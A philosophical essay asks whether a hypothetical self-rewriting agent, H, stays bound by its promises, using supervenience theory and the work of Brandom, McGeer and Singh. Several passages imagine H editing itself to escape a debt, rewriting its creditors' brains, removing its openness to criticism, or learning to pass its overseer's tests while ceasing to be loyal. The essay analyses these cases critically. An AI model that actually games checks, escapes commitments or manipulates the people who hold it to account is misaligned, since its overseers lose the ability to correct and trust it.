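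But even if the coins do move from H's purse to Mara's strongbox, the physical facts about them don't make the transfer a payment. H could be paying its debt, giving her a present, returning a deposit or making her a loan, and the coins would take the same path. Roden makes this kind of point against Brandom's ticket-taker, who opens the door to people with tickets. Opening it fits a rule that admits everyone, a rule that admits only ticket holders born within five miles, and even a rule that admits nobody, if the ticket-taker has made a mistake. The physical facts about the door don't determine which rule applies.

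As scorekeepers, Mara and Tomas must decide whether to treat the delivery as payment, based on what H promised and what their practice of promising requires. They could reasonably refuse if the coins were counterfeit or if H had taken them from Mara's own drawer that morning. They might hesitate if the town had withdrawn that coinage on day 20.

So H has to predict how two other people will judge what it does. This is easier than predicting its own attitudes, because Mara and Tomas are humans, who change slowly. What H has learned about them does not go out of date when H replaces half its brain, provided it keeps the knowledge somewhere. H can also ask them. On day 0 the three could have agreed which coins H should deliver, where and by what hour, and left Tomas to count them. Such terms never cover every case, but human debtors manage with the same gaps. Step 5 is therefore false about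 honouring a promise like this one.

An Agenda belongs to a particular time, which complicates the argument. The H of day 10 may choose every rewrite so as to secure the payment, but the H of day 20 may have other aims and dismantle the device. To guard against this, H could choose rewrites that preserve the entry on its Agenda. For that, H only needs to know whether the stored entry will still set the coins moving, which is again a physical question. H doesn't need to answer the seemingly psychological question of whether its future self would still treat the entry as an aim.

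The promise of loyalty is much harder to convert into a description of physical outcomes. H could list some outward signs of loyalty, such as never repeating Mara's secrets and visiting her when she is ill, but loyalty also requires things that are not on the list. If Mara decides to put all her savings into a hopeless business, a loyal friend might help her or might try to stop her. H would have to understand Mara to know which to do, and a description of physical outcomes is unlikely to contain that understanding. H could also do everything on the list out of calculation rather than loyalty.

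Many promises fall between these two. Someone who agrees to look after a dog for two weeks promises food, water and walks, which are easy to specify, and some attentiveness, which is harder to specify. The six-step argument is stronger the more a promise depends on judgement and feeling, and it has little force against a promise to deliver something by a date.

### Shaping oneself to fit

Roden treats the psychological descriptions of an agent as something to infer from its physical state. When Mara tries to guess what H wants, she also assumes that the answer already exists. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) rejects this picture. On her "regulative view", folk psychology is mainly a practice through which people shape their minds to fit shared norms about what to believe, want and do. This shaping makes people fairly predictable to one another.

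Her model is chess. A novice learns the rules and then, with much correction from other players, trains herself to think and act by them. As she improves, she begins to understand what her opponents are trying to do. If an opponent makes a baffling move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, and they work out which of them it was, rather than trying to discover what strange rules he follows. Even when she is good, she and the other players rely on one another to keep up to standard.

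McGeer lists loyalty among the attitudes that norms govern in this way. There are norms about when loyalty is fitting, how to express it and how to act on it. When Mara tells H that a loyal friend would not sell her letters, she is partly telling H how to be. A human friend who needed the money might agree and still be tempted. McGeer describes people's values as desires that they think they ought to have and try to live by, and people often find that some other desire is stronger. But if H judged that it ought to care more about Mara than about the price of the letters, it could weaken whatever in its structure was pulling it towards the money.

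McGeer also has an unusual account of why people speak with authority about their own minds. She thinks that people who say what they believe or feel are usually expressing a state they are forming, and that they have authority over it because they are its authors. If she is right, when H tells Mara that it is loyal, it is making up its mind to be loyal and inviting her to hold it to that. It need not have deduced its loyalty from a diagram of its brain.

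This suggests that an agent with great control over itself might fit its commitments better than people do. But H's advantage comes from its control over its physical structure, and Roden's problem arises for that kind of control. A chess player improves by playing, without knowing which of her synapses have changed. H can improve in the same way, but then it has no advantage over her. To do better, it must edit itself and find the edit that makes it more loyal rather than, say, more afraid of Mara's disapproval.

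Mara can help with this. H can make a small change, hear from her how it has been behaving, and use what she says to decide whether to keep the change or reverse it. Step 2 excludes this possibility because it requires H to infer the result of a change before making it. Trial and error is slower, but a promise that leads H to keep some changes and undo others still guides its self-interventions. H must change slowly enough that Mara's comments still apply to the agent that hears them. She can also comment only on what she sees. An agent that controls its conduct very well but understands its own attitudes poorly might become expert at passing her tests and stop being her friend without either of them noticing.

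McGeer's view also gives H no motive for taking part. On her account, people understand one another better the more they regulate themselves by shared norms. H could follow those norms more strictly than any human being, or quickly drop them. In human life, the need to bond and coordinate with others supports the norms, but H could edit that need too. The view therefore supports the conditional claim that a hyperplastic agent might, in time, fit its commitments very well if it wanted to and stayed open to correction. Even this claim is stronger than step 6 allows.

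### Being prepared to accept criticism

McGeer holds that a competent participant needs to be open to correction. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami goes further and makes this openness a condition of being committed at all. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, quotes him as saying that someone who fails to live up to a commitment must be prepared "to be self-critical or to be accepting of criticism from another". She must also be prepared to try to do better, but she need not already be disposed to do what she is committed to doing. As Fleig-Goldstein points out, a person can admit that she does far too little for people in need and still be committed to helping them.

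Bilgrami does not think that a commitment is just a disposition, or a disposition to acquire a disposition. Someone may be the type to get hooked on social media without thinking that she ought to be. But if being committed requires a certain preparedness, removing that preparedness removes the commitment, whatever else a commitment involves.

Two rewrites on day 10 would then have different results. In the first, H deletes its inclination to pay Mara but remains willing to hear her complaints and act on them. It is still committed, and can make amends more easily than a human could, by putting the inclination back. In the second, H deletes its capacity to take anything she says as criticism. On Bilgrami's view, H is then no longer committed to paying her, although it has not paid and she has not released it.

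Brandom would say that H still owes the money, just as a recruit who took the Queen's shilling while drunk is still a soldier even if he refuses to hear about his duties. His disagreement with Bilgrami may be partly verbal, because Bilgrami seems to be describing what it takes for someone to hold a norm as her own, which is close to what Brandom calls acknowledging a commitment. If so, after the second rewrite H no longer acknowledges the debt but still owes it.

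The difference matters more for blame. Fleig-Goldstein, who writes about when AI systems could be responsible for what they do, counts a system that violates a norm it isn't committed to as incompetent, and so not morally accountable. On that classification, H could escape blame for not paying on day 30 by editing itself on day 10, which would be strange if H made the edit for that purpose. The view can avoid this result because H was still committed when it decided to make the edit. Mara can therefore blame H for that decision, much as people blame a driver for getting drunk even if she could no longer make decisions by the time she crashed.

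Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment suits a hyperplastic agent surprisingly well. He proposes that a system is committed to something if and only if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards it, meaning that when the system's internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps performing as well as the new limits allow. Observers can apply the test to behaviour, without inferring beliefs or desires from physical structure. Suppose H halves its memory and at once starts writing its debts on the wall. Later it shortens its legs and sets out for Mara's house an hour earlier. Mara could watch H change almost everything about itself and still have good evidence that it was committed to paying her. It is less clear that she would have evidence that H regarded the money as *owed*, since a determined thief might adapt just as cleverly.

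### Who keeps the score

So far, only H has been able to rewrite itself. Mara and Tomas remember the promise from week to week, and their ideas about what counts as payment change little between day 0 and day 30. H can therefore be a very poor scorekeeper and still be bound, just as someone who forgets a debt still owes it. After a drastic rewrite, H could even use Mara and Tomas as a guide by asking them what it had promised, if it still cared enough to ask.

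If Mara and Tomas are also hyperplastic, then by day 10 Mara may have deleted her wish to be paid, and Tomas may have deleted his memory of the promise or changed himself so that he no longer sees what promises have to do with coins. Roden thinks such agents would need "an entirely different idiom" to understand themselves or one another, but he does not say whether it could include talk of commitments. Brandom allows scorekeepers to disagree, but human scorekeepers agree about most things and can argue about the rest. In this community, an agreement could suddenly disappear without anyone having argued against it.

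A written ledger would help somewhat, because no agent could alter it merely by rewriting its own body, but its marks record debts only for readers who treat them as recording debts. Roden borrows an example from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi in which Emma and John belong to a community without language. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red", and Emma kicks him. Her kick alone does not determine which rule he has broken. Human beings manage in practice because they tend to respond to things in similar ways, so Emma's kicks form a pattern that John can learn. If Emma's dispositions changed every morning, her kicks would not form a pattern he could learn.

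The philosopher Joseph Heath has suggested that norms arise when two agents, each expecting the other's reactions and ready to impose sanctions, settle over time into a single pattern of behaviour. Roden follows Hattiangadi in objecting that this assumes the agents can already form expectations and impose sanctions. Even if we grant Heath this assumption, two agents that redesigned themselves faster than they settled into a pattern would never arrive at a norm. A community of such agents might have no commitments at all, which is a worse problem than H's having a commitment that might fail to guide it.

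The agents could avoid this by leaving their scorekeeping alone. Each could keep its memory of promises and its way of interpreting that record, change everything else as often as it liked, and still be hyperplastic. They would have good reason to do this if they wanted to trade or cooperate. But they could not start the practice by promising one another to leave their scorekeeping alone, because that promise would bind them only if some of their scorekeeping were already stable.

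The agents may not need a promise if they rewrite themselves at different times. On any given day, most of them would remember the debts and could correct any that had just changed, as long as the changed agents were still willing to listen. Similarly, a chess club can replace all its members over ten years and go on playing chess if they don't all leave at once.

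## What a social commitment depends on, and what the agent can therefore change

In a town of hyperplastic agents, a debt could vanish overnight because everyone who kept track of it might change at once. When H is the only hyperplastic agent, the debt seems safer, but how safe depends on what makes it true that H owes Mara 100 coins. If H's body alone makes it true, H can end the debt by changing its body. If Mara's and Tomas's attitudes make it true, H would have to change their attitudes to end the debt. If H owes the money because of what it said on day 0, it may be able to end the debt only by paying Mara or persuading her to release H from it.

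Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B if there cannot be a difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. But El Greco did not paint it, and it would sell for much less at Sotheby's. A debt might be fixed by the agent's physical structure, as a painting's colours are by its molecules, or it might depend on something else as well, as authorship does.

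According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, the idea behind most supervenience claims is that one can affect a thing's higher-order properties only by affecting its lower-order ones. A sculptor makes a statue beautiful by changing the marble. Likewise, H can end a commitment only by changing something that the commitment depends on. But not every such change ends the commitment, just as a sculptor can make many small changes to the marble that leave the statue exactly as beautiful as before.

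### Weak, strong and global supervenience

The exact definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Two things are B-indiscernible if they are exactly alike in every B-property.

- A *weakly* supervenes on B if and only if no possible world contains two individuals that are B-indiscernible but not A-indiscernible.
- A *strongly* supervenes on B if and only if the following holds for every individual x in a world w1 and every individual y in a world w2, whether or not w1 and w2 are the same world: if x as it is in w1 and y as it is in w2 are B-indiscernible, they are also A-indiscernible.
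- A *globally* supervenes on B if and only if any two worlds with exactly the same world-wide pattern of B-properties have exactly the same world-wide pattern of A-properties.

Weak supervenience compares things only within a single world. If Anna and Ben are in the same world and have asserted exactly the same things, then either both have said something true or neither has. But someone who says only "It is raining" has said something true in a world where it is raining and nothing true in a world where it is dry. So whether people have said anything true supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what they have said.

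Jaegwon Kim's *Concepts of supervenience* (1984) contains another version of strong supervenience, in which □ means "necessarily":

□∀x∀F∈A[Fx → ∃G∈B(Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

The formula for strong supervenience means that, necessarily, if anything x has a property F from A, then x also has some property G from B, and necessarily everything that has G has F. The formula for weak supervenience leaves out the second □, so the link between G and F only has to hold in the world in question.

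Kim's formulas are stronger than the definitions in terms of worlds, though he at first thought they were equivalent. Suppose that B contains only being tall and being red-haired, and A contains only being a tall redhead. Two people who are alike in both B properties must be alike in whether they are tall redheads, so A supervenes on B. But the formula requires a single property in B that guarantees being a tall redhead, and neither one does. The difference disappears if B also contains every property one can build from its members with "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some", including by infinitely long combinations.

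Global supervenience also comes in several strengths, which differ in what they require when the inhabitants of two worlds can be paired so that partners always have the same B-properties. The strong version requires that partners in every such pairing also have the same A-properties. The intermediate version requires this of at least one such pairing. The weak version allows a different pairing to match the A-properties, so a world physically just like ours could contain the same number of debtors, but with Tomas instead of H owing the money. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, concludes that strong global supervenience is the most advantageous notion of supervenience.

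### Why dependence does not by itself allow inference

H might be certain that its loyalty depends on its body and still have no idea whether a particular rewrite would leave it loyal. One kind of property supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. This doesn't specify which properties go together, or why, and there may be no real dependence between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo, which supervenes on being dusty. Nothing can be both, so no two things can differ in that respect, whether or not they differ in dustiness.

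Davidson could therefore hope to hold both that the mental supervenes on the physical and that there are no strict psychophysical laws, as his anomalous monism requires. Kim objected that strong supervenience implies such laws. Suppose Helen believes that someone has murdered Justin. According to Kim's formula, she has some physical property such that, necessarily, anyone who has it has that belief. This looks just like a strict law from the physical to the mental. Davidson pointed out that a mental change may go with different physical changes in different cases. But that seems only to multiply the laws, since several physical properties would each guarantee the belief.

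Davidson answered that he had meant only weak supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that, on this view, the same physical properties might have gone with different mental properties, or with none, if the past or the laws of nature had been different. But then he has to explain why physically identical people must think alike if they live in the same world, but not if they live in different ones. McLaughlin (2015), in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, examines the dilemma that weak supervenience seems to leave out how the mental depends on the physical, while strong supervenience seems to contradict anomalous monism. He argues that this dilemma is false, but that a related one poses a serious and unresolved problem.

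Retreating to weak supervenience would not help Roden much. H lives in one world, so a link that held there without exception would be as useful to H as one that held in every possible world, provided H knew what the link was.

A more practical reply is that nobody could use such links. William Child, defending Davidson, argued that they would have to include so much physical detail that the same conditions are unlikely ever to occur twice, making the links worthless for prediction. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald argued that strict links are compatible with Davidson's view as long as nobody can state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that any strict law must allow for everything that could interfere, so physics has the same problem. It adds that a law too unwieldy for prediction would still explain what happened. It also objects that the Macdonalds turn a claim about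 the nature of the mind into one about what people currently know.

These are good objections to a defence of Davidson, who meant his claim to hold regardless of what anyone knows. They weaken Roden's argument less, because it requires only that H cannot use the links when it plans. Davidson suggested in one place that the links hold only *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal). That would avoid strict laws, but H would still have the kind of rough generalisation that people already plan with.

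### Two agents with the same body

Suppose that H erases every trace of its promises on day 10. That afternoon, a workshop in another town finishes building an agent, K, that by coincidence is identical to H, particle for particle. K has never met Mara. H owes her 100 coins and K owes her nothing, but nobody could discover this by examining their bodies.

The case would work without the erasure. If H had kept its memories, K would seem to remember promising Mara the money, and might turn up at her house on day 30 to pay. An honest creditor would tell K there had been a mistake. Since H and K live in the same world, the debt does not supervene even weakly on the debtor's present body.

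In *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, Laitinen compares two situations that are alike except that in one he has promised to water his neighbour's flowers while the neighbour is away. He ought to treat the two situations differently, so a full description of his present situation must include the past. A promise that stopped mattering as soon as he made it would be pointless.

Laitinen uses this example to answer an objection to what he calls normative powers, the powers to create reasons directly, such as by promising or consenting. The objection starts from the widely held view that people's reasons supervene on the descriptive features of the world, so an exact duplicate of our world would contain people with exactly the same reasons. It seems to follow that people can change their reasons only by changing the world, and that nobody could create an obligation just by willing it or saying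 so.

He answers by keeping supervenience and widening the base, the set of facts on which the reasons depend. Past promises are part of the world's history. When someone makes a new promise, the change in her will is presumably a change in her brain, and her words are movements of air. An exact copy of all these facts would also copy her obligation. Only someone who placed agents outside the physical world would have to give up supervenience.

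This seems right, but it shows only that promising is compatible with supervenience. It doesn't explain why moving the air in a certain way should oblige anyone to do anything. Kim's objection also applies again. If debts supervene strongly on a base that includes bodies, attitudes and history, then some immensely complicated property drawn from that base guarantees each debt. People who deny that any law could link physical and normative descriptions would have to explain why the link between that property and the debt is not such a law.

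K's case shows that H's body alone does not make H a debtor, but it leaves open whether H could stop being a debtor by changing its body. Being the tallest person in a room also depends on other people, so if two physically identical women are in different rooms, one can be the tallest in her room while the other is not. Yet the tallest woman could stop being the tallest by shrinking, even if nobody else changed. To show that H's debt would survive changes to H's body, one must also assume that owing money does not require the debtor to be in any particular state. Brandom's drunken recruit supports this assumption, since he is a soldier whatever he thinks about it. Bilgrami's view conflicts with it if being committed requires a readiness to accept criticism, because H could delete that readiness.

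### Which commitments H could remove

The table below follows Brandom in assuming that H needs no particular state of mind to remain in debt, as long as it is still the same agent. *Removing* the debt means ending it without paying it and without a genuine release from Mara. Each row adds something the debt depends on, and each column adds something to H's reach, meaning the things it can change at will.

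| What the debt depends on | H can alter its own body | H can also alter records and tools | H can also alter the bodies of Mara and Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's present body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also Mara's and Tomas's present attitudes | No | Only by leading them to forget or change their minds | Yes |
| Also past events | No | No, if the promise is enough by itself; otherwise only by leading them to forget or change their minds | No, if the promise is enough by itself; otherwise yes |

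"Yes" in the table means that some change within H's reach would remove the debt, though H might not know which one. To delete one of Mara's attitudes, H would have to find it in her brain. Roden's doubts about inferring the mental from the physical also apply to her brain, but less strongly because it changes slowly.

The top row may fit a private resolution, such as a decision to take up swimming that nobody else has heard about, but it does not fit a debt, because that row would make K a debtor as well.

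The middle row has the odd consequence that Mara and Tomas could never both be wrong about what H owes. If they both forgot the promise on day 20, H would owe nothing, even if H remembered it. If they both came to think that H had promised 200 coins, H would owe 200. Brandom wants to allow for such shared mistakes, and he does not identify statuses with the attitudes that people happen to have. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, quotes him as denying that talk of attitudes "actually adopted" can replace talk of statuses. Talk of the attitudes that it would be proper to adopt, given the practice, can replace it. Whether it is proper for Mara to demand 100 coins on day 30 depends partly on what H said on day 0. Kiesselbach also notes that Brandom's later writings allow practical attitudes to respond to past ones.

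Brandom's view therefore seems to belong in the bottom row. H cannot alter the past, however much power it has over matter, but it can add to it. If H pays on day 30, or if Mara releases H on day 20, the debt ends because something new has happened, and it remains true that H promised. The last cell of the table concerns whether H could also end the debt by adding a less legitimate kind of event.

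### Rewriting the scorekeepers

Suppose that H alters Mara's brain so that she cheerfully announces that she doesn't want the money. Laitinen discusses three conditions for valid consent, taken from the philosopher Kent Hurtig: the person must be competent, must know the relevant facts, and must not be coerced or manipulated. Releasing someone from a promise is much like consenting, and this is a clear case of manipulation. Mara's words no more settle the debt than if H had obtained them at knifepoint. H has also added a serious wrong to the history on which its standing depends, so it may now owe Mara more than before.

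Suppose instead that H, without asking to be released, removes every memory of the promise from both Mara and Tomas. Nobody in the town now holds H to anything. An example of Laitinen's suggests that H might still owe the money. Two strangers meet in a desert, beyond the reach of any institution. One volunteers to fetch water for both from the oasis, and the other gladly accepts and rests in the shelter. The volunteer comes back without any water for him. Laitinen thinks that the volunteer's word gave him an extra reason to bring it, on top of the other man's thirst. The example gives only limited support to the idea that promises can bind without scorekeepers as well as without institutions, because the man in the shelter remembers the promise and presumably resents its breach, which makes him a scorekeeper. A closer parallel to Mara would be a man who had forgotten that anyone had gone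 for water.

Kiesselbach gives a different reason why it is hard to imagine that the debt is gone. In his defence of Brandom, a claim that someone has a normative status expresses the speaker's own practical attitudes, which interact with other people's and help to shape them. Such a claim is never a report from outside every practice. People who hear about H and think that it still owes Mara 100 coins are therefore keeping score too, and H cannot reach them. A sceptic could reply that these people are applying their own norms to a town that has lost its own. That may be so, but historians do much the same when they write that a long-dead king cheated his bankers, and they do not usually mean that he did so only from a modern point of view.

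How much of the social relation between H, Mara and Tomas remains depends on whether H stops interfering. If H rewrites Mara and Tomas once and then leaves them alone, they are independent people again, with a gap in their memories. They can accept new promises from H and complain if it breaks them. Mara might notice that her accounts do not add up and ask why.

If H keeps adjusting Mara and Tomas so that they always agree with it, their attitudes can no longer correct anything H does. Kiesselbach emphasises Wittgenstein's distinction between thinking that one is acting correctly and actually doing so. Other people help to maintain that distinction because they can disagree. Mara and Tomas no longer can, so asking them what it owes would tell H only what it already thinks. They might still attribute a debt to H if it wanted them to, but it could make them stop at any time. Brandom's account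 needs people who can hold one another responsible, and H has left nobody in the town who can do that. The three would still share a history in which H made a promise and then took over the people who could have held it to that promise.

### Saved states and test copies

If H had a complete record of Mara's body from the day before the promise, it could put every particle back where it had been. Everything about her that depended only on her body would then be as it was on that day. H would not have to find the memory of the promise in her brain or know what any of her neurons did.

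H can use the same method on itself for better purposes. Suppose H stores a complete description of its physical state on day 5, when it acknowledges its debt to Mara. It makes a large change on day 10, and by day 12 Mara has convinced it that it no longer takes debts seriously, so it restores the saved state. H can reason as follows.

1. On day 5, H was in physical state P and acknowledged the debt.
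2. Whether H acknowledges the debt supervenes on its physical state.
3. After the restoration, H will be in state P again.
4. So after the restoration, H will acknowledge the debt.

H does not have to know any general law, or which features of P are responsible for its attitude to debts. Weak supervenience is enough, because day 5 and day 12 belong to the same world. (The standard definitions leave out times, but it is easy to treat H on day 5 and H on day 12 as the two things to compare.)

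Restoring a saved state is a counterexample to Roden's claim that the agent could not reliably infer the psychological outcome of *any* self-intervention. H can infer the outcome from supervenience, which Davidson accepts. It also weakens the reply that psychophysical links are too detailed to use because the same conditions never occur twice. In human life they probably never do, but a hyperplastic agent can deliberately recreate them. Even if supervenience holds only other things being equal, restoring an old physical state will probably bring back the psychological state that went with it.

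However, this method erases everything H has learned since day 5, including what went wrong. It also restores the Agenda that led to the change on day 10, so H may make the same mistake again unless it leaves itself a note. H could try to restore only the parts that seem to concern debts and keep its recent memories, but then it would not be an exact copy of its earlier self, and supervenience guarantees nothing about things that are only nearly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a single misplaced brush stroke, which can greatly affect a painting's aesthetic value.

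A saved state can only take H back to something it has already been. To test a new design before adopting it, H could build a separate agent, C, with that design and ask Mara to spend a week with it. If she finds C trustworthy, H can adopt the design. C can leave its own structure unchanged during that week, so the test could work even if Roden is right that nobody could interpret an agent that keeps changing itself.

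H must then decide which state of C to copy, because C's body will have changed during the week, if only by storing memories of it. If H copies C's final state, supervenience supports the conclusion that H will at first be as trustworthy as C is at that point. But H will also seem to remember a week it did not live through, and will lose any of its own memories that C lacked. If H copies C's initial state, it must also assume that an agent starting in that state will develop in H's circumstances much as C did. Engineers make a similar assumption whenever they put a prototype into production, and they are usually right. But H would learn little from the test about the next design it wanted to try, so it would have to build another copy.

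### Surroundings and history

Saved states and test copies are reliable only for states of mind that depend on the agent's body alone. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a thought experiment from 1975, suggests that many do not. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound other than H2O. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could be alike in every neuron, yet when they each think that water is wet, the woman's thought is about H2O and her double's is about the other compound. The usual conclusion, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, is that the content of a person's mental states depends on her environment as well as on her intrinsic features. This is one reason physicalists often state their view in terms of global supervenience, which compares whole worlds.

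Suppose that H tests C for a week in a sealed house, with an actress playing Mara. By the end, C is devoted to the woman it calls Mara. H copies C's final state into its own body and goes home. H's body alone may not determine whether H is now loyal to Mara or to the actress. H could avoid this problem by testing C with Mara herself, but H would first have to realise that C's surroundings mattered, and it could not learn that by studying C's design.

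Davidson's own example, from a 1987 paper, concerns history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By pure chance, it also turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that it could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and that it could not mean anything by its words. If he was right, K does not even believe that it owes Mara money, although it would use the same words as H. The example is hard to reconcile with Davidson's claim that people in the same world who are physically alike must be mentally alike, unless a person's physical properties include facts about her past.

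The restored H has a very different history from the Swampman's. It met Mara and made her a promise, and its state on day 12 was caused by its state on day 5, through the record, rather than by a bolt of lightning. Someone who thinks that thoughts require the right history could accept this one, if the agent is still H after the restoration. C is a harder case because, although H built it deliberately, it has no past of its own before the test, and its apparent memories come from things that happened to H or to nobody.

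Restoring H's physical state would bring back some of its tendencies on any view of what H's thoughts are about. A body in a given physical state is disposed to respond to the same stimuli with the same movements, whatever the content of its thoughts. If H in its day 5 state was disposed to carry 100 coins to the last house in the lane on day 30, it will have that disposition again after the restoration. The payment may require nothing more. Loyalty is harder to restore this way because it is directed at a particular person, and what makes her the person H is loyal to may lie partly outside H's body.

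Restoring a saved state also cannot bring back a debt. If Mara released H from its promise on day 11, and on day 12 H restored its state from day 5, H would again acknowledge a debt of 100 coins but would owe her nothing.

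## How a later rewrite could end, breach or empty a commitment

If H restores an old state, it can come to acknowledge a debt that no longer exists. Mara has more to fear from the opposite case, in which H still owes her the money but its rewrite on day 10 removes something that would have led it to pay. Someone who says that H "got rid of" its promise in this case could mean any of four things.

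- The commitment is *gone*. H owes Mara nothing, although it has not paid and she has not let it off.
- The commitment is *breached*. It exists, and H has failed to do what it promised.
- Mara has *released* H by giving up her claim.
- The commitment is *empty*. It exists, but it makes no difference to what H does.

A commitment can be empty without being breached, as when a man who has forgotten promising to meet his sister's train happens to be at the station buying a newspaper. It can also be breached without being empty, as when someone agonises over a promise for a week and then breaks it. Mara's position also differs between cases. After a release, she has nothing to complain about. If the commitment has ended without a release, she can no longer demand the coins, though she may object to whatever H did to end it.

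### How commitments ordinarily end

Computer scientists who design systems of interacting programs need to specify when one program's commitment to another begins and ends. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the group whose norms apply and that settles disputes, and p is the condition that must come true. H's promise to pay would be written C(H, Mara, the town, Mara gets 100 coins from H on day 30). Singh lists six operations on commitments.

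| Operation | What it does | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into existence | Usually the debtor, for example by promising |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | Normally the debtor, by making p true |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it |
| Release | Lets the debtor off | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Makes someone else the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
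| Assign | Makes someone else the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

H could keep a promise about its own condition by rewriting itself. If it had promised to stop being afraid of Mara's dog, the right rewrite would keep that promise. But H can't pay Mara 100 coins just by rewriting itself.

What H does on day 10 looks more like cancelling, because a debtor can cancel without the creditor's agreement. On Singh's account, though, debtors normally cancel by saying the right thing in the right circumstances, and H says nothing when it rewrites itself at night. The group's policies may also forbid cancellation, allow it at will, or allow it only if something else happens first. H would not need to rewrite itself if the town let debtors cancel loans at will, and a rewrite would not help if the town forbade cancellation.

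A rewrite could help H get out of a commitment if the policy mentioned the debtor's state of mind. Suppose a singer joins a choir for as long as she enjoys it. She usually can't stop enjoying it just because she wants to leave, but H could rewrite itself to do so. Such a clause would let H leave whenever it liked, so Mara would be unwise to accept it from H.

Singh proposes a way to describe commitments in artificial systems and does not argue that human promises must work this way, but his list fits ordinary promising well. Except in special cases like the dog and the choir, H does not perform any of the six operations just by changing itself.

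### Whether H can release itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal them whenever he likes. His general reason was that whoever can bind can also release, so someone bound only to himself is not bound. If Anna promises herself that she will swim every morning, she can let herself off on the first cold morning, because the promise she made is also hers to waive.

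H can remove on day 10 whatever its promise to Mara put into it on day 0, but that doesn't release it from her claim, so Hobbes's argument doesn't apply to this promise. In Singh's notation, Anna's promise has her name in both the first and the second place, so she can release herself as creditor. H's promise has Mara's name in the second place, and H's power over its own structure doesn't let it act for her. If Mara assigned H the right to collect the 100 coins, H would owe the money to itself, and Hobbes's argument would then apply.

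Private commitments are more vulnerable. Dorsey (2016), in *The Normative Significance of Self*, adapts an example of Sartre's in which a young man, Jean-Paul, must choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. He privately commits himself to staying. Dorsey thinks that Jean-Paul now has stronger reason to stay than before, even if he has promised her nothing, she expects him to leave, and he has no particular wish to stay. (Dorsey argues that the commitment strengthens reasons that Jean-Paul already had, rather than creating new ones.)

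If Dorsey is right, Hobbes was too quick to assume that people's private decisions put no pressure on them. But on Dorsey's account the pressure comes from a fact about the sort of person Jean-Paul has become, and H can change facts of that sort. If H had committed itself only privately to looking after Mara, a rewrite could erase that commitment. Dorsey mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that private commitments are internal to the person who makes them, whereas a promise requires someone else to take it up. Mara took up H's promise on day 0.

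### Forgetting, disowning and misunderstanding

Suppose first that H erases its memory of the promise. Singh gives the example of posting a letter that offers a student a research job. He is committed as soon as he posts it, before she knows about it. If the letter gets lost, he can escape the commitment, but only because nobody else is aware of it, and anyone who presented the letter could prove that the commitment had existed. So a commitment's existence doesn't depend on who knows about it. H's commitment survives the erasure, though it may become empty. Mara can prevent that by reminding H, if H is willing to believe her.

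If nobody reminds H and day 30 passes, H has breached the commitment. Forgetting is often a partial excuse, but a poor one for an agent that deleted the memory on purpose. H would have a better excuse if it had deleted the promise by mistake while clearing out old memories of town meetings. H would owe the 100 coins in either case.

The promise of loyalty is different because H could breach it by deliberately forgetting. A man who no longer recognises his wife because of an illness has not been disloyal to her. But if H deletes every memory of Mara on day 10 because she has become inconvenient, it has been disloyal that day, whatever it does afterwards.

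Next, suppose H remembers the promise but stops acknowledging it. The debt still exists, because Mara and Tomas can correctly attribute it to H. If H announces that it will not pay, it is trying to cancel the debt, which it can't do if the town does not let debtors cancel loans. H may also argue with Mara when she complains. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that a debtor who cancels is committed to not opposing the creditor's complaints, but Singh leaves this to local policy, because in some places people expect defaulters to argue. The commitment may not be empty either, since H might think the debt isn't its own and still pay to avoid trouble with the town.

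H could also change what it understands by its words. Suppose it alters its concept of a coin to include buttons. On day 30 it brings Mara 100 buttons and sincerely tells her that it has paid. Singh requires that people judge whether p has come true by looking at the world, not into any agent's mind, unless p is itself about someone's mind. He distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it *appear* green to the creditor. H promised that Mara would get 100 coins, not that H would think she had, so it has breached its commitment without knowing it. The commitment was not empty, because it is the reason H brought her the buttons.

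A change in H's understanding of loyalty would be harder to classify than a mistake about coins, which Mara and Tomas can easily correct. If H comes to think that a loyal friend should tell Mara how bad her paintings are, it may have distorted the promise, or it may have learned something about friendship. People also revise their ideas of loyalty, and their friends sometimes welcome the change.

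### Making itself unable to pay

Suppose H earns its living by carrying heavy loads. On day 10 it rebuilds itself into something too delicate to carry them, and by day 30 it has no money. Many philosophers accept the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. It seems to follow that H has no obligation to pay on day 30. If so, an agent that can disable itself at will can escape any obligation it wants to.

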